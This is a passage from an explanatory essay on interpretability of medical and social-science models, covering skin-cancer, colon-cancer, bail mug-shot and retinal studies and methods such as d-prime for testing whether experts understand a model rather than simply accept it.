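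DeGrave and colleagues could change colour precisely, but they had no reliable way to add a pigment network or remove skin texture without changing something else. They converted each of 20,260 magnified photographs to a format that stores colour separately from brightness, shifted the colour, and converted the photograph back. They then ran all five programs on the altered photographs.

The outputs moved in the directions the dermatologists' notes implied. Pinker photographs made DeepDerm's output more benign and Scanoma's more malignant. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. In a program with a cut-off of 0.5, a fall that size would lower a score of 0.6 to 0.43 and change the classification from malignant to benign.

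This test comes close to the definition of understanding used here. The notes correctly implied how each program would respond to altered photographs, almost none of which the dermatologists had seen. A person who merely trusted the programs could not have predicted that the same tint would push two of them in opposite directions. But the test covered only one feature and only the direction of its effect. How often the dermatologists noted a pink tint does not measure how strongly it affects a program, because the count also depends on how noticeable the tint is and how readily the generator produces it.

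The recolouring also helped settle what the dermatologists had seen. Pinker skin could be inflamed, which has some medical meaning, or just photographed in a different light. The researchers tinted the whole picture evenly, so the result shows that a change in lighting or camera settings is enough to affect the output. Photographs of the same mole from two phones could therefore get different answers.

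A similar attempt with brightness failed. In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference, and it consistently appeared in the malignant versions. This might mean that the programs give more false alarms to people with dark skin, or that they respond to shadows or poor exposure. Even the second possibility could harm people with dark skin, because manufacturers often tune cameras for light skin. DeGrave and colleagues changed the brightness of the photographs to separate these possibilities, but the answer varied greatly with how they changed it.

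The generators may have caused the confusion. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, note that generators of the type DeGrave used tend to mix up patients' characteristics with lighting and camera type. A generator that has learned to darken a picture may darken the skin and dim the lighting together, and no dermatologist could tell the two changes apart by looking. Photographs of the same people in different light would be a better test.

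### What the dermatologists could have missed

DeGrave and colleagues let the dermatologists describe anything they noticed, but people can report only what they can see and put into words. Models can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye, which eye doctors find hard to do. A skin-cancer model might likewise use a pattern that dermatologists have no name for, and they could look at it without mentioning it.

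The generators also belong to a family that handles large changes of shape poorly, so they might rarely enlarge a mole even if a program responds strongly to size. They are unlikely to add features that are rare in the photographs, such as stitches. The counts treat each feature separately, so they would not reveal that a program responds to hair only when the mole is pale.

The screening may also have removed evidence of how the programs decide. The dermatologists rejected photographs with visible flaws, which makes sense because a flaw can distract from the change that matters. But if a program relied on something that looks like a flaw, such as a smear on the lens, they might have thrown out the photographs that showed this. Requiring each photograph to pass for all five programs could also have removed photographs on which one program behaved unusually.

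The two dermatologists generally agreed on which features mattered and in which direction, but not on how often each appeared, so the ranking of features is rough. DeGrave adds that specialists with different training might notice different things. For example, an expert in magnified images might focus on the pigment patterns she uses in her own diagnoses.

Experts can also be wrong about which features are improper. The researchers first treated brown spots on the surrounding skin as doubtful because melanoma guidelines don't mention them. DeGrave's later account cites evidence that sun-damaged skin surrounds melanomas more often than harmless moles, so the spots may be a useful clue. The researchers' judgment of the feature may therefore need revising, but the dermatologists' notes were still correct about what the programs used.

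### Looking inside the network

The skin-cancer study examined only each program's inputs and outputs. Researchers can also study the calculations in between. DeGrave describes experiments on individual nodes, the small units of calculation that make up a network. Nodes in the early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and nodes in later layers to more complicated things such as faces or lettering. But a large network may have millions of nodes, and many don't respond to anything a person can easily describe, so a doctor could not work through them one at a time.

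Another method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, starts with a doctor's concept, such as "several colours". A researcher looks for a direction in the network's internal numbers that represents the concept, then calculates how the output would change if those numbers moved a little in that direction. The result applies to a set of images rather than a single patient. The method depends on the network representing the concept as a single direction, and DeGrave decided against using it partly because he doubted that assumption. It also tests only concepts that somebody has thought of, so it would probably have missed skin texture in the programs he studied.

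Altered images avoid that problem, and researchers have used them in other parts of medicine. Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes a similar method for eye photographs and chest X-rays. Researchers freeze a finished model and train an image generator on it.

Ilanchezian and colleagues altered retinal images with a diffusion model, a newer kind of generator that starts from a noisy picture and removes the noise in small steps. At each step, a model trained to detect eye disease adjusts the picture towards "healthy" or "diseased", while a penalty on differences from the original keeps the patient's blood vessels in place. They then asked eye doctors and AI researchers to pick the artificial image out of a set. The participants could not do this with colour photographs of the retina, but they did better than chance with cross-sectional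 scans.

Realistic images help specialists focus on signs of disease instead of flaws in the picture. But realism is a form of plausibility and doesn't show that an image is faithful to the model. A diffusion model has learned what disease looks like from thousands of diseased retinas, so it may draw convincing signs that the disease-detecting model hardly uses. The nudges also came from two models combined, an accurate one and another trained to withstand tiny changes to an image, so the images don't reflect either model alone.

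Ilanchezian and colleagues mainly propose using the images to teach doctors and patients. To find out what the accurate model relies on, eye doctors would have to list the differences between the healthy and diseased versions without knowing which was which. Researchers would then have to change those features one at a time in real photographs and check whether the model's output changed as expected from the doctors' lists.

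## Can people learn new facts from a model's explanations?

The dermatologists who compared altered photographs learned a lot about five skin-cancer programs, but they were not trying to discover anything new about melanoma. Other researchers hope that people can also learn about the world from models. If a model predicts an outcome better than experts can, it may be using a feature they have overlooked, and an explanation might reveal that feature.

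To learn a new fact from a model's explanation, people need evidence about both the model and the world. The model's output has to depend on the feature they think they have identified. The feature also has to predict the real outcome when people measure it without the model's help. Studies of colon cancer and of bail hearings have provided some evidence of both kinds.

### Tumour cells beside fat

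Doctors decide how to treat colon cancer largely by its stage, which records how far it has spread. Patients at the same stage can still fare very differently, and knowing who is at high risk would help doctors decide who needs chemotherapy. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) describe a model that predicts survival from slides of tumour tissue. They trained it on scanned slides from an Austrian hospital, labelled with how long each patient had survived but not with which features of the tissue mattered.

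The model was useful but far from exact. When the researchers compared new patients who had died of the cancer within five years with patients who had not, the model gave the higher risk to the right one about 70 percent of the time. The facts that doctors already record, such as the depth of the tumour and whether it had reached the lymph nodes, accounted for only 18 percent of the variation in its scores. To find out what else the scores depended on, the researchers took these steps:

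1. They divided the slides into small square patches. A separate network, which measures how alike two images look, turned each patch into a list of numbers.
2. They used those numbers to sort the patches into 200 clusters of similar-looking tissue.
3. They measured how much of each cluster every patient's tumour contained.
4. They fitted a simple formula that predicted the survival model's score from these amounts.

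The 200 clusters accounted for 73 percent of the variation in the scores in one group of new patients and 80 percent in another. Two hundred kinds of tissue are too many for a person to keep in mind, but ten of them accounted for 57 and 61 percent of the variation in the same two groups, and three pathologists described each of the ten.

The cluster most strongly associated with high risk showed small clumps of abnormal tumour cells beside fat, which Wulczyn and colleagues call the tumour adipose feature. The model gave patches from this cluster an average risk score of 2.76, and no other cluster among the ten averaged more than 0.97. Patches that showed the tumour invading blood or lymph vessels, a warning sign that pathologists already use, averaged 1.03.

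The model averages its calculations over all the patches it receives from a patient. Someone who knows this and can recognise the feature can therefore say that the predicted risk would rise if more of a tumour looked this way. But she could not say whether the fat, the tumour cells or their closeness raises the predicted risk, because the researchers did not alter the patches to separate these possibilities.

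Much of the fat around the bowel lies outside its muscular wall, so the feature, tumour cells beside fat, may only mean that the tumour has grown through the wall, which pathologists already record. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore looked separately at tumours in the same depth category. The feature still predicted survival among these patients, so depth alone does not explain the link.

The researchers then tested whether people could recognise the feature in 200 patches. Three people who were not specialists in tissue pathology correctly classified 90.0, 93.0 and 95.5 percent, and two pathologists 87.0 and 90.5 percent. People could evidently learn what the cluster looked like. But recognising a feature in a small patch is easier than judging a whole tumour, and the test does not show that a person's judgment would predict anything about a patient.

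### Pathologists who worked without the model

L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, ran that test at an Italian hospital. Two pathologists studied examples of the feature and practised on archived cases. They then independently examined slides from 258 new patients through an ordinary microscope, without knowing the patients' outcomes. They rated the feature as absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread.

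The pathologists gave the same rating in 72 percent of cases, and agreed in 90 percent on whether the feature was widespread. Some of that agreement is due to chance. The feature was widespread in only about a quarter of the tumours, so two people who each gave that rating to a random quarter of the cases would agree 63 percent of the time. The kappa statistic corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and theirs was 0.69. L'Imperio and colleagues report a kappa of only 0.23 to 0.28 for pathologists looking for vessel invasion on standard slides.

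The pathologists settled their disagreements to produce one rating for each patient. The researchers compared these ratings with survival, adjusting for cancer stage. The table gives hazard ratios, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. A ratio of 1.55 means that at any given time, patients with the feature were dying at 1.55 times the rate of the comparison group.

| Comparison | Death from any cause | Death from the cancer |
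|---|---|---|
| Several places or widespread, compared with one place or absent | 1.55 (1.07 to 2.25) | 1.86 (0.95 to 3.62) |
| Widespread, compared with absent | 1.87 (1.23 to 2.85) | 2.29 (1.09 to 4.70) |

Four years into follow-up, 34 of the 63 patients with the widespread feature had died (54 percent), compared with 60 of the other 195 (31 percent). These figures are not adjusted for stage. Smaller amounts of the feature seem to have made no difference, since patients who had it in one place or several died at about the same rate as those without it.

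The evidence about deaths from the cancer itself is weaker. In the first row of the table, the main planned comparison, the interval includes 1, so the feature may not have predicted these deaths. The estimates are imprecise because the hospital's records attributed only 36 of the 123 deaths to the cancer. The researchers warn that they may have missed some cancer deaths.

In most of the experiments on doctors described earlier, the doctors could see the model's output, so they could improve by copying it. These pathologists had no output to copy. Their ratings predicted survival because they had learned to recognise something in the tissue, and they could keep using it without the model. But nobody asked them to predict the model's score for a new slide, so the study measured what they had learned about tumours, not about the model.

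### A sign that pathologists had already described

The tumour-fat feature was less new than it seemed. Pathologists in Germany had separately described a sign called SARIFA ("stroma areactive invasion front areas") from their own microscope work. A tumour has this sign if a gland or a group of at least five tumour cells at its edge directly touches fat, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between. SARIFA also predicts poor survival.

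In *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) examined 175 published patches with the tumour-fat feature and found direct contact between tumour cells and fat in 66.9 percent of them, including all 25 of the most typical ones. They found no direct contact in 125 patches without the feature. In the patches that had the feature but no direct contact, a strip of other tissue often separated the tumour cells from the fat, or only mucus from the tumour touched the fat.

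This overlap is good evidence that the feature is real. A cluster can reflect a quirk of one hospital's slides or of the network that sorted the patches, but neither quirk would have affected pathologists working from their own observations. The comparison itself was less independent, since six of its twelve authors had worked on the tumour-fat feature. The overlap also shows that people could have found much the same sign without a model. The colon study is therefore better evidence that explanations can lead people to true facts than that they lead to facts experts could not find on their own.

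The pathologists' version may also be more exact. In a public collection of tumours, Reitsam and colleagues found 138 without direct contact between tumour cells and fat. In 45 of these, tumour cells were close to fat, but those patients did not have significantly worse survival than the other 93. Direct contact may therefore be what matters, and the cluster may combine it with cases where tumour cells are only close to fat. However, the groups were small and overall survival was somewhat shorter in the 45 (P = 0.22), so closeness without contact could still carry some risk.

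### Mug shots and bail decisions

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, used a model to look for unknown influences on judges. Using only a defendant's mug shot, the model predicted whether the judge would jail the defendant, whereas the risk scores that courts use predict what the defendant will do. In the data, from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, judges jailed 23.3 percent of the defendants used to test the model. They jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted chance of jail 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest.

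The researchers first checked whether the model had only picked up what people already knew. Age, sex, race, skin colour and traits that psychologists had studied, such as how attractive or trustworthy a face looks, accounted for only about 22 percent of the variation in its predictions. Adding laypeople's guesses about whom judges would jail barely changed that figure.

A heat map did not help the researchers find the rest. The one they tried on a model that predicts age highlighted almost the whole face, because age affects almost every part of a face.

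They therefore used an image generator, as in the skin-cancer study, to produce pairs of artificial mug shots that differed in the model's prediction. In one pair, the predicted chance of jail was 13 percent for one face and 41 percent for the other. They showed 54 online workers 50 pairs each and asked them to guess which face had the higher predicted chance of jail. The workers learned the right answer after each guess and earned five cents for each correct one. At first, they were right little more than 50 percent of the time. After 30 pairs, they were right 67 percent of the time.

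The workers passed this prediction test, though only by a modest margin. Most studies of doctors include no such test. The task was easier than it would be with real defendants because the generator minimized irrelevant differences between the paired faces. When other workers saw pairs of real mug shots and guessed whom a judge had jailed, they were right only 51.4 percent of the time, even with feedback.

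The workers then described the differences they had seen. Nearly 40 percent mentioned how well-groomed the person looked. To look for a second feature, the researchers trained a new model on jailed and released defendants matched for grooming, so that grooming could no longer help distinguish the two groups. They made new pairs with this model and showed them to 52 other workers. About 22 percent of the comments described a wider or fuller face, which the researchers call "heavy-faced".

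| | Well-groomed | Heavy-faced |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the model's predictions that the feature accounts for | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Difference in jailing between the top and bottom quarters for the feature | 5.5 points lower | 7 points lower |

Both differences are larger than the 4.8-point gap between people arrested for violent crimes and people arrested for other crimes. But together the two features account for only about 6 percent of the variation in the model's predictions, and adding everything already known raises this to only 27 percent. The ten tissue clusters, by contrast, accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in the colon model's scores.

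### The ink-blot problem

Ludwig and Mullainathan worried that people might read their own ideas into morphed faces, as they do with the ink blots in a Rorschach test. If the researchers had studied the faces themselves and thought of grooming, nobody could have told whether the idea came from the model or from their own imagination.

As a safeguard, the researchers had people outside the project name what they saw in the pictures, and looked for agreement among them. Three research assistants who did not know the study's findings sorted these workers' comments into categories, and a comment counted only if at least two assistants put it in the same category. When one worker named grooming, 31 percent of the workers who had seen mostly different pairs also named it, close to the 35 percent among workers in general, so the agreement did not depend on a few striking pictures.

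Agreement among the workers does not show that the difference they saw was real, because they may have shared a stereotype of what a criminal looks like and read it into the faces. In a stronger test, 343 other workers rated 32,881 real mug shots for grooming on a nine-point scale. If the first group had imagined the difference, these ratings should have had no relation to the model's predictions, but the predictions fell as the ratings rose. The researchers then used the same method to confirm a second feature, heavy-facedness.

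Using real photographs also protected the study from the image generator's errors, such as changing the beard and the lighting together. If a difference existed only in the generated pictures, ratings of unaltered mug shots would be unlikely to confirm it.

There was a similar danger in the colon study when three pathologists put the clusters into words. The safeguards were a recognition test, which showed that other people could find the same thing, and the use of data from 258 new patients.

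### What expertise adds

The people who named the features of the mug shots were not experts in criminal justice. Ludwig and Mullainathan questioned 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal-aid society to find out whether experts already knew about these features. When asked how judges decide whom to jail, the staff talked about criminal records and judges' misunderstandings of the law. Race was the only aspect of appearance they mentioned. After seeing real mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face, but the staff mentioned other features more often.

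Yet over 360 guesses, these practitioners guessed whom judges had jailed about as well as the model did. Together, their guesses and the model's predictions accounted for about twice as much of the variation in judges' decisions as either did alone. This suggests that the practitioners and the model relied on largely different information, and the practitioners had apparently learned theirs from experience. The comparison is rough because it included only 15 people.

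The researchers showed the practitioners real mug shots, not the morphed pairs, so we can't tell from the study whether experts would have named the features sooner or named different ones. They might have done no better, because the task needed little special knowledge. People look at faces all their lives and have the words to describe them.

Tissue slides are different. People without specialist training recognised the tumour-fat feature at least as well as the pathologists did, but recognising a pattern is easier than saying what it is. Someone who can't tell a tumour cell from an inflamed one could sort the patches correctly without knowing what she had found. Pathologists could describe the cells, see that the pattern might only be a sign of depth, and define a stricter version based on direct contact. They also knew which signs were already in use, which people need to know to judge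 whether a finding is new.

Expertise can also make new facts harder to learn. *Unbiased identification of novel subclinical imaging biomarkers using unsupervised deep learning* (2020) argues that accepted beliefs may prevent experts from proposing new signs of disease. In Han and colleagues' experiment, doctors favoured models that highlighted the part of the lung they would have looked at. This habit would be a particular handicap when looking for new facts, because doctors who trust only explanations that match what they know would reject the ones that could teach them something.

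Both methods rely on a person to identify the pattern, a limit that more expertise would not remove. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that their method cannot produce a wholly new concept, because a person has to put the difference into words. Clustering is a little more flexible because it can collect examples of something that has no name yet, but people still have to see what the examples have in common.

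### Signs in the retina

Photographs of the retina offer a quicker test of whether people can learn from a model. Models can predict a patient's sex from these photographs, and hospitals already know the patient's sex, so researchers can check people's answers without waiting years to see who survives. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021), clinicians with no coding experience built a model that was right for 86.5 percent of photographs from the source it was trained on and 78.6 percent of those from an eye hospital.

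Delavari and colleagues (2023) derived a sign of a patient's sex from a retinal model and taught people to use it. As in the colon study, people had to apply the sign themselves. But this sign, unlike the colon one, isn't useful to doctors, who don't need a photograph of the retina to find out a patient's sex. The study is valuable because it shows that people can learn to see something they had missed.

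Finding the sign is the hard part, and heat maps have been of little help. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* (2024) reports that heat maps could not identify which features of the retina reveal a person's sex. In *Learning from small data* (2023), when models misclassified the sex of the person in a photograph, the heat map for the correct sex often still highlighted sensible parts of the eye, such as the blood vessels. An eye doctor looking for a new sign could easily have taken such a map as a clue.

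The clinicians who built their own model found a better clue by comparing its accuracy across patients. At the eye hospital, the model was right for 85.4 percent of healthy eyes but only 69.4 percent of eyes with disease at the fovea, the spot that gives sharp central vision. This suggests the model used something in or near the fovea, though the comparison does not show what.

A pattern also has to hold for other patients before anyone tries to learn from it. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra et al., 2020) noted that nobody had yet reproduced the best-known result on predicting sex from the retina. *The benefits and pitfalls of machine learning for biomarker discovery* (Ng, Masarone et al., 2023) warned more generally that machine learning may find a pattern that holds in one sample of patients but not elsewhere.

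In recent work on eye disease, this approach is not yet a routine source of discoveries. *The Clinical Significance of Imaging Biomarkers Discoverable by Anomaly Detection Methods* (Wittmann, Seeböck and colleagues, 2026) reviews programs that search retinal images for anything abnormal. The programs can identify signs of disease that eye doctors already know, especially those with sharp contrast and clear edges. Wittmann and colleagues say such methods may discover new signs in future.

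### Sullivan's argument about evidence

Emily Sullivan argues that people can learn about the world from a model without fully knowing how it works, provided that evidence connects the model to the phenomenon. A pathologist who could follow every step of the colon model's calculation would know exactly how tumour cells beside fat raise the score, but not whether patients with such tumours die sooner. To know that, she would need evidence about patients. With that evidence, she can learn something about colon cancer from the model even if she doesn't understand most of the calculation.

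A critic could reply that evidence about the world is not enough, because researchers need some understanding of the model to know what to collect evidence about. The colon model predicted survival in new patients from the start, so it already had a good link to the phenomenon. But pathologists could not learn anything from it until they saw from the clusters which tissue received high scores.

The reply is right, but it does not refute Sullivan, who claims only that people can do without a full account of how a model works. The disagreement is about how much they need to know, and the mug-shot study suggests that a little can be enough. Two features accounted for 6 percent of the variation in the model's predictions, yet they led the researchers to find sizeable differences in how often judges jailed people.

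People might even reach a true fact through a false explanation, so a successful discovery doesn't prove that anyone understood the model. If the clusters had misrepresented what the colon model relied on, the ratings of the 258 Italian patients would have predicted survival just as well, because the model played no part in that test. In the mug-shot study, the discovered fact went slightly beyond the model. Heavy-facedness still helped to predict judges' decisions after the researchers accounted for the model's own prediction, so the workers' ratings contained information that the model had not captured.

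The result of Sullivan's test also depends on what people claim to have learned. The link is fairly strong for the claim that widespread tumour cells beside fat indicate a worse outlook, which is supported by evidence from Austrian and Italian patients and by pathologists who independently described a similar sign. The link is much weaker for the claim that contact with fat makes the cancer more dangerous. Reitsam and colleagues found that two genes involved in processing fat were more active in tumours with the feature, and that patients whose tumours had high activity in these genes tended to do worse. These findings fit the idea that tumours draw on nearby fat, but they are also correlations, and nobody has shown that patients would live longer if doctors could block the contact.

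Medicine has often gone wrong by accepting a plausible mechanism too early. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) collects arguments for and against using explanations to make discoveries. One argument against it is based on the history of breast cancer surgery. Surgeons long preferred to remove the whole breast and much of the surrounding tissue because they believed this would make cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that it did not. If a pathologist finds the hypothesis about tumours and fat convincing, that is a reason to test it but not yet to change anyone's treatment.

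In the mug-shot study, the phenomenon is how judges behave. The ratings show that judges jail well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants less often, but they don't show that appearance is the reason. A well-groomed defendant might also have more money or fewer problems with drugs. The researchers had workers rate the mug shots for signs of poverty and poor mental health, and checked who had been arrested for drug offences. Both features were still associated with judges' decisions after the researchers adjusted for these differences.

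The researchers also ran an experiment in which other online workers played the judge. They randomly assigned each artificial defendant a criminal record and altered how well-groomed or heavy the face looked. The workers were more likely to jail defendants who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. Because the researchers assigned these looks at random, we can conclude that appearance affected the workers' choices. But the workers were not judges, and their choices did not send anyone to jail.

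Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that faces don't predict further crime well enough to justify the weight that judges seem to give them. They calculate that to justify this weight, the connection between mug shots and later arrests would have to be nearly twice as strong across all defendants as it is among those released. That would require the connection to be nearly five times as strong among jailed defendants as among released ones. They consider this implausible, though there are no later arrests to study for jailed defendants.

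They present both features as hypotheses and leave it to later experiments to test whether either one affects judges' decisions. They suggest, for example, changing defendants' grooming before their hearings to see whether judges release more of them.

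## What evidence would show understanding rather than acceptance?

The experiment with morphed faces tested online workers on the model itself by asking them to guess its output. Most experiments on doctors record only their decisions, but these can still show something about what the doctors have learned if researchers analyze responses to correct and incorrect advice separately.

### Two explanations that raise accuracy

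In an invented example, a program tells doctors whether patients have pneumonia and is right in 80 percent of cases. Because the answer is either yes or no, a doctor who rejects the program's advice is right exactly when the program is wrong. Researchers randomly assign doctors to see the advice alone, the advice with explanation A, or the advice with explanation B.

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Followed advice overall | Accuracy | d′ |
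|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 80% | 60% | 76% | 72% | 0.59 |
| With explanation A | 90% | 75% | 87% | 77% | 0.61 |
| With explanation B | 85% | 40% | 76% | 80% | 1.29 |

The accuracy figures count the right advice that doctors followed and the wrong advice that they rejected. For the advice alone:

0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.72

Both explanations raised the doctors' accuracy, but in different ways. Doctors who saw explanation A followed more of both the right and the wrong advice, and their accuracy rose because right advice was four times as common as wrong advice. Doctors who saw explanation B followed no more advice overall than those who saw no explanation, but they were better at choosing which advice to follow. A trial that measured only accuracy would count both explanations as successes.

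Psychologists measure how well people tell two kinds of thing apart with a statistic called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). Here it is:

d′ = z(right advice followed) − z(wrong advice followed)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50 percent, about 1 for 84 percent and about −1 for 16 percent. A doctor who follows right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0, however trusting or suspicious she is. The three groups' figures are:

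- advice alone: 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59
- explanation A: 1.28 − 0.67 = 0.61
- explanation B: 1.04 − (−0.25) = 1.29

Explanation A barely changed the doctors' ability to tell right advice from wrong, as measured by d′. If their d′ had stayed at 0.59 while they followed 90 percent of the right advice, their accuracy would have been 76.9 percent instead of 77. Greater willingness to follow the program therefore accounts for almost all of the gain in accuracy.

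Subtracting one percentage from the other would give 20, 15 and 45 points, which makes explanation A look slightly harmful. The two measures differ because d′ adjusts for how little room a percentage near 100 has to rise. This adjustment assumes that doctors' confidence in right and wrong advice follows bell curves of equal width, which may not be true of real doctors. On either measure, explanation A did not help doctors tell right advice from wrong.

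Even explanation B does not prove that anyone understood the program. A doctor who never looks at the screen might diagnose 85 percent of cases correctly, whether or not the program is right. She would then agree with 85 percent of its right advice and 15 percent of its wrong advice, which gives her a d′ of 2.07. The intensive-care doctors described earlier had a d′ of about 1.5 for telling unsafe doses from safe ones, probably because they compared each dose with their own.

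Random assignment shows that explanation B caused the improvement, because the doctors in the three groups were otherwise alike. But the explanation may have worked by drawing doctors' attention to a shadow on the X-ray that they had overlooked. They would then have learned about the patient without learning anything about the program.

### Predicting the model's output

A more direct test is to ask people what the model will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. The other judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The test on new inputs had four stages:

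1. The students studied 16 examples with the true answers and the model's outputs.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

In another test, the students saw a case, its true answer, the model's output and a slightly changed version of the case. They predicted the model's output for the changed version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

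The researchers chose the inputs so that the model was wrong about half of them. A student who ignored the model and always gave the true answer would therefore score only 50 percent.

Before seeing explanations, the students were correct about 63 percent of the time for film reviews and 71 percent for incomes. Hase and Bansal then compared five kinds of explanation and found clear benefits from two. LIME's factor lists raised accuracy on incomes by 11 points, and explanations that showed a similar stored example raised accuracy on altered inputs by 9.5 points. The other kinds may have helped a little, but the margins of error were around ten points either way.

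Even the two successes are uncertain. If no explanation had worked, about one of the researchers' 20 comparisons would still have reached statistical significance by chance. The students also studied the examples twice, so some of their improvement may have come from the second look. That would have made the explanations seem more useful than they were, yet most still produced no clear gain.

The model's output changed from positive to negative when the review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" became "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". One explanation of the original output consisted of the word "bittersweet", meaning that the model would very probably call a similar sentence positive if it contained that word. The students could not learn from this what the model would do without the word. After seeing the various explanations, they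 gave the right answer only 7 times out of 13.

The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better when they gave higher ratings. Asking doctors whether an explanation makes sense to them is therefore a poor substitute for a prediction test.

Confidence can be just as misleading. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to altered questions. For example, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car might become one about a sports car. When the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700.

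Some of the explanations misled the volunteers. In one, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic.

### Passing the test without knowing the model

Testing people is expensive, so some researchers test a model instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trained one model to predict another's outputs and used its score to estimate how useful the explanations would be to people.

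Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found a weakness in this approach that also matters for human experts. They asked language models to predict how another model would classify various texts, half of which it had classified wrongly. With only a description of the task and the names of the categories, the language models scored above 70 percent on several sets of texts. Perfect knowledge of the true answers would have earned 50 percent, so they must also have predicted at least 40 percent of the other model's mistakes:

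0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.70

The language models had no information about the model they were predicting, but presumably some of the same texts misled them. A radiologist could likewise predict a program's mistakes without understanding it, since a blurred X-ray that causes the program to err may mislead her too. So besides including the program's mistakes in the test, researchers need a comparison group that sees no explanations, and cases on which the radiologist and the program would go wrong in different ways.

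Poché and colleagues also tested a common remedy, replacing the names of the categories with labels such as "Class 1". The explanations that then scored highest revealed which category each label stood for but contained no information about how the model classified anything.

Researchers can use altered inputs to distinguish knowledge of the model from knowledge of medicine. If they digitally erase the drain from an X-ray of a collapsed lung, only a radiologist who knows that the program detects drains has good reason to predict that its output will fall.

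### Predicting outputs without catching mistakes

People who can predict a model's output may still fail to notice when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 laypeople estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some saw the model's simple formula, which added $1,000 per square foot and $350,000 per bathroom, while others saw the same predictions without the formula. Three of the experiments also included versions of the model with eight factors instead of two.

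In the first two experiments, participants who saw the two-factor formula best predicted the model's output. But they followed its predictions on ordinary apartments no more closely than participants who saw the eight-factor model without its formula. They would have made smaller errors on average by copying the model.

The researchers also invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which would be of little use to someone living there. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not, even though they should have been better able to spot the problem.

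Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. In the fourth experiment, a message pointing out this combination removed the difference. Seeing the formula also did no harm in the third experiment, where participants estimated every price themselves before they knew there would be a model.

The prediction test itself is another possible cause. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's output before giving their own price. Those who could see the formula tended to guess high, correctly, and may then have kept their own price too close to that guess. Those who could not see it seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed too low. This mistake may have helped them choose a more sensible price.

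The participants were laypeople and the formula was very simple, so doctors might behave differently. Still, the experiments show why a doctor's failure to catch an error does not prove that she misunderstands the model. Whether people notice an error also depends heavily on what they are trying to do. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment by searching the formula for a weakness, whereas the participants saw the same formula while trying to price apartments.

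### Planted faults and false explanations

Engineers can build a faulty model on purpose and ask experts what is wrong with it. Because the engineers know the fault, they can distinguish a correct account from one that is convincing but false. The trial with biased pneumonia ratings used faulty models, but the clinicians were not asked to identify the fault.

Such a test must also include sound models, since an expert who reports a fault in every model will catch all the real ones. Suppose experts report a shortcut in 70 percent of the models that have it and in 20 percent of the models without it. Their d′ is 1.37. If they instead report it in 60 percent of the models without it, their d′ falls to 0.27, although they catch just as many faults.

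Researchers can use false explanations to test whether an explanation's content matters. The insulin study did this by shuffling the factors in its lists. For X-rays, researchers could show each doctor a heat map from another patient's image. If doctors do equally well with real and false heat maps, the benefit must come from something the two share, such as the extra time spent looking or the reassurance of seeing any explanation.

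If doctors do worse with false heat maps than with real ones, the content of the heat maps affects their performance. But the doctors may still have learned nothing about the model, because a false heat map may have just drawn their attention to the wrong part of the lung. Researchers therefore need to compare how well doctors predict the model's output with each kind of heat map, as well as how well they diagnose patients.

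### Checking an expert's account of the model

Experts can easily imagine more than an explanation shows, so they should describe what a model relies on without consulting one another. The two dermatologists who compared altered photographs of moles worked separately. If independent experts give the same account, it is unlikely to come from one person's imagination.

But experts' shared training can lead them all to the same mistake. Five radiologists who agree that a pneumonia program uses the cloudy part of the lung may only be saying what they would use themselves. Their agreement would be better evidence that they understood the program if they named something their training gave them no reason to expect, such as the letters a technician puts in the corner of the image.

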